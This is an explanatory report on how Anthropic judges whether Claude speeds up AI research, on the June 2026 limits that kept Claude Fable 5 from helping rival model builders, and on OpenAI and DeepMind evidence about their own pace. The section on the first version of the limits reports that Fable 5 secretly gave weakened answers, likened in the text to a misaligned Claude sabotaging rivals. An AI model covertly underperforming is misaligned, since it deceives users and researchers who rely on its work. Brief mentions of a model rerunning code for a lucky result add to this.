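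One problem was that the survey's scale was too coarse to show that the risk was very low. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance of a drop-in replacement would have chosen the same answer as sixteen who saw no chance. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have biased answers downwards. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and described the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it didn't correct anyone who had misunderstood in the other direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.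 Since developers in METR's own trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them, METR also doubted that staff could say what a fairly new model might do after three months of better tooling.

A larger objection was that the survey asked whether Claude could replace a researcher, and even a correct finding that it could not would leave open whether it could greatly speed up research. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people keep choosing the direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could accelerate enormously. Claude has been improving in roughly this way, with its ability to execute tasks ahead of its judgement, so the objection has become more important with each model since.

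METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Public use is good evidence, but Anthropic doesn't have it when making decisions before release, and would never have it for a model it kept internal.

The review was not fully independent either. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication because it and METR were still piloting the arrangement. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic redact only sensitive information.

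### Mythos Preview and the bend in the trend

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it published them without doing so. Staff reported that the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

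The company put more weight on everyday experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is applied, had talked to employees, watched how research was going and judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed judgement but admitted that its basis was hard to show to others. It published a few of the model's failures as examples. In one, Mythos Preview finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

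To detect an acceleration, Anthropic introduced a new measure, the Anthropic capability index or AECI. It is a version of an index by Epoch AI and combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The AECI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on the same scale. In a standard form of the theory, a model of ability *A* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an

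expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

where *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Two models can therefore receive comparable AECI scores without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together. Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of the latter its own.

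Anthropic then plotted its best models' scores against time, leaving out any model that did not set a new high. It picked a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and calculated the

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means a steady pace and a ratio of 2 a doubled one.

As a toy example, take a company that releases a model every six months. The first four score 100, 106, 112 and 118, a gain of one point a month. The fifth scores 133, when the trend would have put it at 124. If the model at the breakpoint counts towards both lines, the slope ratio depends on where the company puts the break:

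| Breakpoint | Scores on the later line | Earlier slope (points a month) | Later slope (points a month) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 106, 112, 118, 133 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Third model | 112, 118, 133 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model | 118, 133 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The rows differ only in their breakpoint. A later breakpoint leaves fewer ordinary gains to dilute the jump, so the same jump can look like anything from a moderate acceleration to far more than a doubling.

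For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used each of the three preceding models as a breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86, just short of a doubling, to 4.3. The model's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed it. Still, the jump was large by past standards. According to a passage from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 system card, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That is about five months ahead of the trend.

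### Four reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for denying that AI had caused the pace to double.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that people had made the advances. The researchers involved confirmed in interviews that they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Outsiders cannot check this because the company keeps the details of the advances secret, although it gave external reviewers more information than the public. Even with full details, the interviews would depend on people's judgment of how the work would have gone without AI. Researchers who came up with an idea themselves may give little credit to a model that ran the many experiments in which it failed.

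Anthropic also argued that the slope ratio is backward-looking. If AI did contribute to building Mythos Preview, it was an earlier Claude, and Mythos Preview's contribution to its successors had yet to appear. Greenblatt, whose formula links faster staff to faster progress, replied that this makes the newer model more worrying. If weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one would probably speed it up further. Greenblatt's point is sound. The time lag means the slope ratio can't show that Mythos Preview speeds up research, but the lag is no evidence that the model doesn't. An acceleration would also become visible only in the next model or the one after, months after staff started working with the model that caused it.

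Another reason was Anthropic's estimate that quadrupling its staff's output less than doubles the pace of progress. That estimate is plausible under most published assumptions.

Finally, Anthropic investigated several major research contributions that people credited to Mythos Preview in its first weeks of internal use. It reported that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had in fact reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed help that nobody noticed, such as many small improvements across many projects.

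The interviews are the only evidence about what caused this particular jump. A reader who disregards them can still doubt that AI doubled the pace, but has no strong reason to think AI contributed little.

An outside tester's findings also suggest that Mythos Preview is a capable assistant with poor judgement. Given an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement those four insights. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time and partly because it misjudged its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

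Anthropic ruled that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Some later models needed little further examination because they were less capable than one that had already fallen short of the threshold. Anthropic found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not extend what its best model could do, and found the same of Claude Sonnet 5 in June.

### Mythos 5 and a step that did not become a slope

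Claude Mythos 5 did extend the frontier, so Anthropic had to make a new ruling in June. The model also gave the company its first chance to see whether the jump in April had begun a period of faster progress. In the toy example, a score of 139 for a sixth model would show that the company had made a one-time jump and then gone back to gaining one point a month, while a score of 148 would show that it was still gaining at the new, faster rate.

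Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. Both models were a similar distance above the old trend line. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upwards once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its earlier rate. The company argued that if AI had begun to compound its own progress, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line than Mythos Preview.

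The two models came out about two months apart, and Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points, close to the roughly 2.3 expected at 13.6 points a year. But the interval is too short for much confidence. A doubled pace would have brought about 4.5 points, only some two points more, while the 95% range around each score is between six and eight points wide. Part of that error affects both models equally and cancels in a comparison, but one new model after two months is still weak evidence that progress isn't accelerating. The measure also lags behind any speedup. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only three and a half months when Mythos 5 came out, and much of Mythos 5 may have been developed before they started using it.

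METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. The tasks were not hard enough to reveal the limit of its abilities. Drawing also on some further information from Anthropic, METR judged the model a "roughly on-trend" advance, probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

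Anthropic took this as consistent with its own ruling, which it is on the question of replacement. METR's test provides less evidence about acceleration. METR had itself pointed out a month earlier that progress could speed up dramatically before anyone had fully automated research, and a set of software tasks can't measure how fast a company is moving.

### Eight times the code and "well short" of a doubling

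In the Mythos 5 system card, published on 9 June, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully but was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the overall pace. Anthropic had reported in an essay five days earlier that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Many readers took the essay as evidence of runaway acceleration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited the code figures under the heading "Acceleration without limits".

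The same evidence can support both of Anthropic's statements because the essay counts lines of code, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. Anthropic based its ruling on internal measures of how much AI accelerates its research. It keeps most of these measures private for competitive reasons, but said it had published some of them in the essay.

The gap between those two quantities depends on how much progress speeds up when staff work faster but compute stays the same, and that number is disputed. Suppose that eight times the code meant eight times the useful output from every researcher, an inference Anthropic itself warns against. With the weak effect that Anthropic's earlier estimates imply, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of about 1.5, well short of 2. With the stronger effect in Greenblatt's formula, it would rise by a factor of about 2.4, which is more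 than double. On Greenblatt's assumptions, then, the two statements are compatible only if the true gain in output is a good deal smaller than eightfold. It almost certainly is, since Anthropic calls the figure an overstatement and its research staff put their own gain at about fourfold.

The threshold requires the doubling to last, and since the July revision, help from AI that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not count towards it. Code output could therefore keep rising for years without meeting the threshold.

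### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic found it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and ruled on the same two grounds, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research and that no model was close to replacing its researchers.

In August Anthropic disclosed a more capable model, Model 2, that it had not released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of many exploratory versions trained for internal use, and staff were already using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model like this can speed up Anthropic's research even though rivals and outside testers can't buy access to it. Anthropic has also begun to review models before its own staff use them widely, and its review of Model 2 included a limited trial in better-controlled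 settings. But the review is short and comes before most of the experience that Anthropic's rulings depend on.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, little more than a month's progress at the old rate. Model 2 did much better on CoBench, a new test that Anthropic built from problems its staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Model 2 found the cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

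CoBench is closer to the company's real work than earlier tests, but it covers only diagnosis, and people had already identified each problem and found its answer. Oddly, Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5 has the higher AECI and the set excludes Mythos Preview's easiest problems.

More important, the two measures disagree about Model 2. Mowshowitz guesses that the AECI understates the model's capabilities, because Anthropic had no reason to give an internal tool a wide range of skills. If he is right, the AECI could miss the kind of model that matters most for the feedback loop, one that is exceptionally good at AI research but ordinary at everything else.

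In August, Anthropic concluded that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. It was less sure of this assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic had reported a similar loss of confidence in April, when it reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview.

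The August report partly answers one of METR's criticisms. In February Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted the company to argue for it. In August Anthropic also looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors, and found much smaller effects. Some of this evidence is very slight, such as the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, which came from one interviewee.

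Anthropic also explained why it now regards a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning rather than the danger itself. The outcome it fears most is automation that compounds until one year brings an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold. In the example Anthropic uses to define its threshold, a normal year brings a ninefold scaleup, so that would be roughly 3 to 10.5 years of progress in one year, compared with two years at a doubled pace. The warning is useful only if Anthropic notices it in time, and a measure that trails the models by several months would use up some of that time.

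By the time a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects, recorded all its critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for threats, systematically assessed its models' alignment, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing all of this. If Anthropic soon ruled that a model had crossed the threshold, it would therefore be unprepared by its own standards, which is a reason for outsiders to check each ruling that a model has not crossed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

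Mowshowitz also no longer reads such thresholds literally. Mowshowitz would expect Anthropic to rewrite a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hadn't. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July change matters more, because the company could now come to depend on AI to keep progress at the same pace without ever ruling that the threshold had been crossed.

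### What the judgement now depends on

The old suite of research tasks still gives Anthropic a way to compare models, but it can no longer rule anything out. Mythos 5 passed the highest human mark on every task but one:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Highest human mark, and the hours of work it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 431 times faster | 300 times faster (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
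| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 70 times faster | 4 times faster (4 to 8 hours) |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 29.5 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 85.3% of complex tests | 90% (40 hours) |

Even the compiler task left little room for improvement, since Mythos Preview had scored 77.2% on it two months earlier. The 1 September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer had a separate section on the suite. It covered CoBench, broader measures of acceleration, the AECI, examples of the model's shortcomings and the results of outside testing.

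Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. METR's testing was again consistent with this. But a model in line with current trends can still add to the speed-up if the trend is upward. By Anthropic's index, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose steeply between February and August.

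To judge whether Claude could replace its researchers, Anthropic relies mainly on what its staff see in their daily work with the model. This is probably better evidence than any benchmark, because it covers the long, poorly defined tasks that benchmarks leave out. But the evidence is private and comes from people whose employer is about to release the model. To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research, the company relies on the AECI and on internal measures that are mostly unpublished. Outsiders can follow the AECI's method but can't repeat the calculation, because most of the benchmarks belong to Anthropic.

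In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had suggested gathering more direct evidence by tracking how algorithmic efficiency changes over time and how much the company spends on each input to its research. Anthropic already defines a normal year partly by a threefold gain in efficiency. If it published the actual gain each year, along with the growth in its compute and staff, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up and how much of any speedup more people and chips could explain. They would depend less on the company's word at a time when a model might soon cross the threshold, as Anthropic told investors in November.

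## The June 2026 limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build rival models

Anthropic's rulings concern the pace of its own progress, but selling a strong model to the public can also speed up other developers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried to prevent this with new classifiers, which automatically checked each request for work on frontier language models. Anthropic's examples of such work were software pipelines for pretraining, infrastructure that spreads a training run over many chips, and AI chip design.

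Anthropic did not apply these limits to itself. Its staff had extensively used Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, before the release, and they could keep using it to build the next Claude.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic gave a safety reason for enforcing the ban with classifiers, citing section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report. The company was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, though unsure how serious the danger was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also argued that the terms alone restrain only customers who respect them, and that classifiers would keep Claude from helping those most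 willing to break them.

Within two days Anthropic had added national security as a reason for the limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson said the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. The safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, took China's AI labs to be the main target. That may be right about the motive, but a check for pretraining pipelines applies equally to American labs.

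### Earlier steps against competitors

Anthropic had already acted against a competitor in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, according to Wired. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Engineers at a leading rival evidently found Claude useful, but neither company reported how much time it saved.

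The next month, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation copies abilities Claude already has. An engineer can also use Claude to build a training system, which can improve a model without training it on Claude's answers. Fable 5 had separate classifiers for distillation and for this kind of engineering work.

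In its risk assessment, Anthropic treats it as plausible that large rivals use Claude in their research. After a model's general release, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned Claude could undermine research and development inside "other high-resource AI developers". It had done the same for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is an assumption about likely use, so it doesn't show how many people at those companies use Claude or what they use it for.

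### The first version weakened answers in secret

In the first version of the limits, Fable 5 kept answering flagged requests, but Anthropic made the answers worse and did not tell the user. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it.
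- A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity, and so its behaviour, in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, to behave differently.

In this version, Anthropic planned to deliberately make Fable 5's work worse. Both Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe the plan as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the original text says Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". A silent switch would at least have given users an older model's best work.

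Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in every 10,000, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The low figure is unsurprising, because very few organisations train frontier models, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers were right. If one request in every 10,000 were frontier work and the classifiers flagged it along with two others, two-thirds of the flagged requests would have been flagged by mistake.

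Secrecy also harmed people whose requests Anthropic never flagged. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the post that Willison was sharing, gave the example of a small travel app whose developer had trained its ranking model. When Claude gives such a developer bad advice on training, the developer can't tell whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, a problem with no solution or a hidden limit. Claude already presents guesses as fact often enough for that doubt to persist.

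The policy uncomfortably resembles a risk Anthropic had assessed in the same document. A misaligned Claude might undermine a rival's research by giving plausible but inferior help. Anthropic had now arranged for Claude to do something similar on purpose, though only in a narrow area, and it disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document.

### Protest and reversal

People began protesting within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) collected many of the responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared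 that concentrating these abilities in a few hands would slow research on diseases such as cancer, because that research increasingly depends on AI.

Others worried about the effect on academics who test models or study AI in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher measuring a model's skill at machine learning could have unknowingly tested the weakened version and published the wrong result. That would also have made it harder for outsiders to judge how much Claude can speed up AI research, and Anthropic already keeps most of its own evidence on this private.

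Late on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly and flag few innocent users by mistake.

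That reason makes engineering sense, and the company warned that the visible version might produce more false alarms. Fable 5's visible biology filter had already produced bad ones. The day after the release, it moved an Understanding AI journalist to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?" But the explanation leaves out the mistakes users can't see. Innocent users can respond to a visible false alarm by rephrasing the question, complaining or using another product, but they may build on an answer that was secretly weakened.

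On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. In the Claude apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have an older model answer instead.

The older model, Opus 4.8, is clearly weaker at this kind of work. It scored less than half as high as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's training-speed test. A rival restricted to Opus 4.8 still has a capable assistant and loses only the difference between the two models.

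### Competition or safety

Making the limits visible settled the complaint about deception, but not the complaint that Anthropic was protecting its business and calling it safety. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Some of Anthropic's own wording supports the critics. A heading in the revised system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says that a biology request may be refused because it could enable biological harm, and a frontier-model request because it could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. The guide does not mention the pace of AI progress or other developers' safeguards.

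Anthropic says it limits this use because rivals may lack safeguards comparable to its own, which suggests an exemption for those that have them. It already lets vetted life scientists and organisations that defend against cyberattacks apply for fuller access to its models. Its help pages describe no similar route for a developer willing to show that it manages the risks of frontier models well. A company concerned only with safety would have reason to offer one, but might still decide against it because a competitor's safeguards would be difficult to judge and the competitor might not want Anthropic to inspect them.

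In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepted that the motive might be partly competitive but still thought the limits legitimate, though he called the original secrecy a serious mistake. A company may choose not to sell its best tools to its competitors. That principle supports Anthropic's right to impose the limits, but it doesn't show whether they make AI development safer. The limits could slow a dangerous race or fail to, whether or not the motive was selfish.

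### Howard's reverse rule

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic had the rule backwards. Goldman quotes his objection that Anthropic, the top lab, lets itself use its top model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez reproduces, Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

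A simple example shows what each rule would do. Suppose that a lab progresses at 1.3 times the ordinary pace with the newest Claude and at 1.15 times with an older one. These figures are close to what Anthropic's two staff surveys of early 2026 imply under its own assumptions about compute. Suppose also that the leader starts six months of ordinary progress ahead of a rival, and that the rival has no comparable model of its own. After a year:

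| Who may use the newest model for frontier work | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Leader's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15.6 months | 15.6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader (Anthropic's rule) | 15.6 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| Everyone except the leader (Howard's rule) | 13.8 | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| Nobody | 13.8 | 13.8 | 6 |

Howard's criticism is correct about both the speed of the frontier and the gap between the leader and its rivals. As long as the leader stays ahead, the frontier advances only as fast as the leader does. Howard's rule slows the frontier and narrows the gap, while Anthropic's rule widens the gap without slowing the frontier.

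Howard's "by definition" is wrong, though. The leader still has its researchers, its compute and its older models, so in the example the frontier moves 13.8 months in a year instead of 15.6. A rival that started only one month behind would also pass the leader in under seven months and push the frontier forward itself. The ban would then apply to the new leader, which could use the former leader's model instead. That model would be almost as good, so the rule would restrict two closely matched labs very little. It slows the frontier most when one lab is far ahead.

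Anthropic's rule is instead meant to delay developers that may be less careful. In the example, the rival needs 4.6 months to reach the leader's starting level if it can use the newest model and 5.2 months if it can't, so the limits delay it by about two and a half weeks. The delay would be longer if each new Claude gave a much bigger speed-up than the last, and shorter if the rival had good models of its own, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. The limits therefore most affect labs without a strong coding model, which are not the ones closest to the frontier.

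Howard's rule is much harder to enforce than Anthropic's because it requires the consent of the one company that would lose by it. Anthropic can already apply its own rule without anyone's consent, since every request to Claude passes through systems it controls, though its classifiers will make mistakes and can't affect anyone's use of other models. Under Howard's rule, somebody would also have to decide which model is best, and public rankings leave out unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2. A lab could escape the rule by not releasing its best model, which would leave everyone else worse off.

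Outsiders would also need to check what the leader's staff and agents were doing. An inspector could use work records like those behind Anthropic's index of Claude's role to see whether a forbidden model was being used. But a company is unlikely to accept such inspection alone while its competitors carry on, so the rule would probably need a government or a binding agreement among the labs.

Giving everyone access also creates safety risks, because the strongest models can help with dangerous work outside AI research. Howard's rule could keep hacking and biology restricted and open only the model's AI research skills. But it would still speed up every developer behind the leader, including those that lack safeguards, which Anthropic says are the reason for its limits.

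### The limits after June

Anthropic kept the limits and extended them to more models. By autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also applied them to Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. It describes a "narrow set" of tasks that includes distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Including them fits the national security reason from June, because a developer that can't buy the leading American chips has to write efficient kernels for other chips.

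The classifiers also seem to have become more accurate. According to the same page, frontier-model development was among the categories with the fewest false alarms in September. Anthropic now charges customers for these refusals even when they receive no answer, to discourage large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards. It still warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier, so customers can be charged for mistaken refusals.

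It is less clear whether the limits apply to Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, opens by describing strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In late November, the developer guide named Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models with classifiers, but not 5.2. Neither document is good evidence that Anthropic dropped the limits. Anthropic's summary of the safeguards on Fable 5.1 also mentioned only biology and cybersecurity, although the limits did apply to that model.

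According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the cheaper Opus 5.5 has classifiers for frontier-model work similar to Fable 5's and hands flagged requests to Opus 5, which has none. Anthropic judged Opus 5, released in July, to be about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. Within two months of restricting Fable 5, Anthropic was therefore selling roughly the same ability without the restriction. Rivals get each new level of Claude's help with frontier work somewhat later than Anthropic's staff do, and the limits lengthen that delay without making it permanent.

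## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about their own speed-up

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can speed up their research with their own capable models and coding agents. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that frontier companies were already using AI to accelerate AI research, often with models they had not yet released. Experts at the workshop disagreed about how rapid the effects would be. In the autumn both companies published evidence about their own pace, but measured different things.

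### Google DeepMind finds no significant acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. End-to-end acceleration means that the whole process of producing a better model gets faster, not just one part of it, such as coding. The report also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work but "humans remain involved".

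The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

The 88% figure doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because steering a change can take a person anywhere from a few minutes to most of a day. Suppose every code change used to take a person equally long. If AI now makes 12% of changes alone and the rest take as long as before, developers can make 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as many changes. If the rest take half as long, developers can make about 2.3 times as many. The steady capability index is better evidence for DeepMind's conclusion, since it tracks the models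 the work produces. But as with Anthropic's index, a speed-up would show up in it late.

Google also has a counterpart to Anthropic's AI research threshold. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists the critical capability levels for automating and for accelerating AI research as "not reached". FutureSearch considered DeepMind well short of even its alert thresholds for AI research, and estimated about a 31% chance that the lab would report crossing them before the end of 2027.

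### Does Kavukcuoglu's statement contradict this?

In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, and stressed that people would keep overseeing it.

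Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the compute that DeepMind uses to develop the next versions of Gemini. If that part is large, their control of it matters more than the share of code they help write, because research depends so much on compute.

The October report and the November interview are mostly compatible, because AI can help with many steps while people remain involved in nearly all of them. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about models newer than Argon, and AI may have contributed more to those. He was partly explaining why the lab released models faster, and it can do that without its best model improving any faster.

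The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what made Argon better. In October DeepMind credited compute and investment, while Kavukcuoglu said AI played a major part in a series of models that included Argon. Both could be right if agents helped researchers use the extra compute well, but the October explanation would then be incomplete.

The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a formal assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was using a loosely defined term in an interview. Google also has a financial reason to talk about self-improvement. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calling it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending. A safety report has its own bias, though, since a lab that finds a dangerous acceleration may have to act on it.

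### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a vast amount of text. At each position it gives every possible token a probability. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

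loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. OpenAI compared its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 gives 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of *e*^−0.99, or 37%, and the unreleased model 48%. Small differences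 in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. They fitted one straight line to the models up to February 2026 and another to later models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.04 would take 22 months at the old rate and three months at the new one.

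Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute that goes into it, would instead suggest a slowdown. A simple version is

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*α*)

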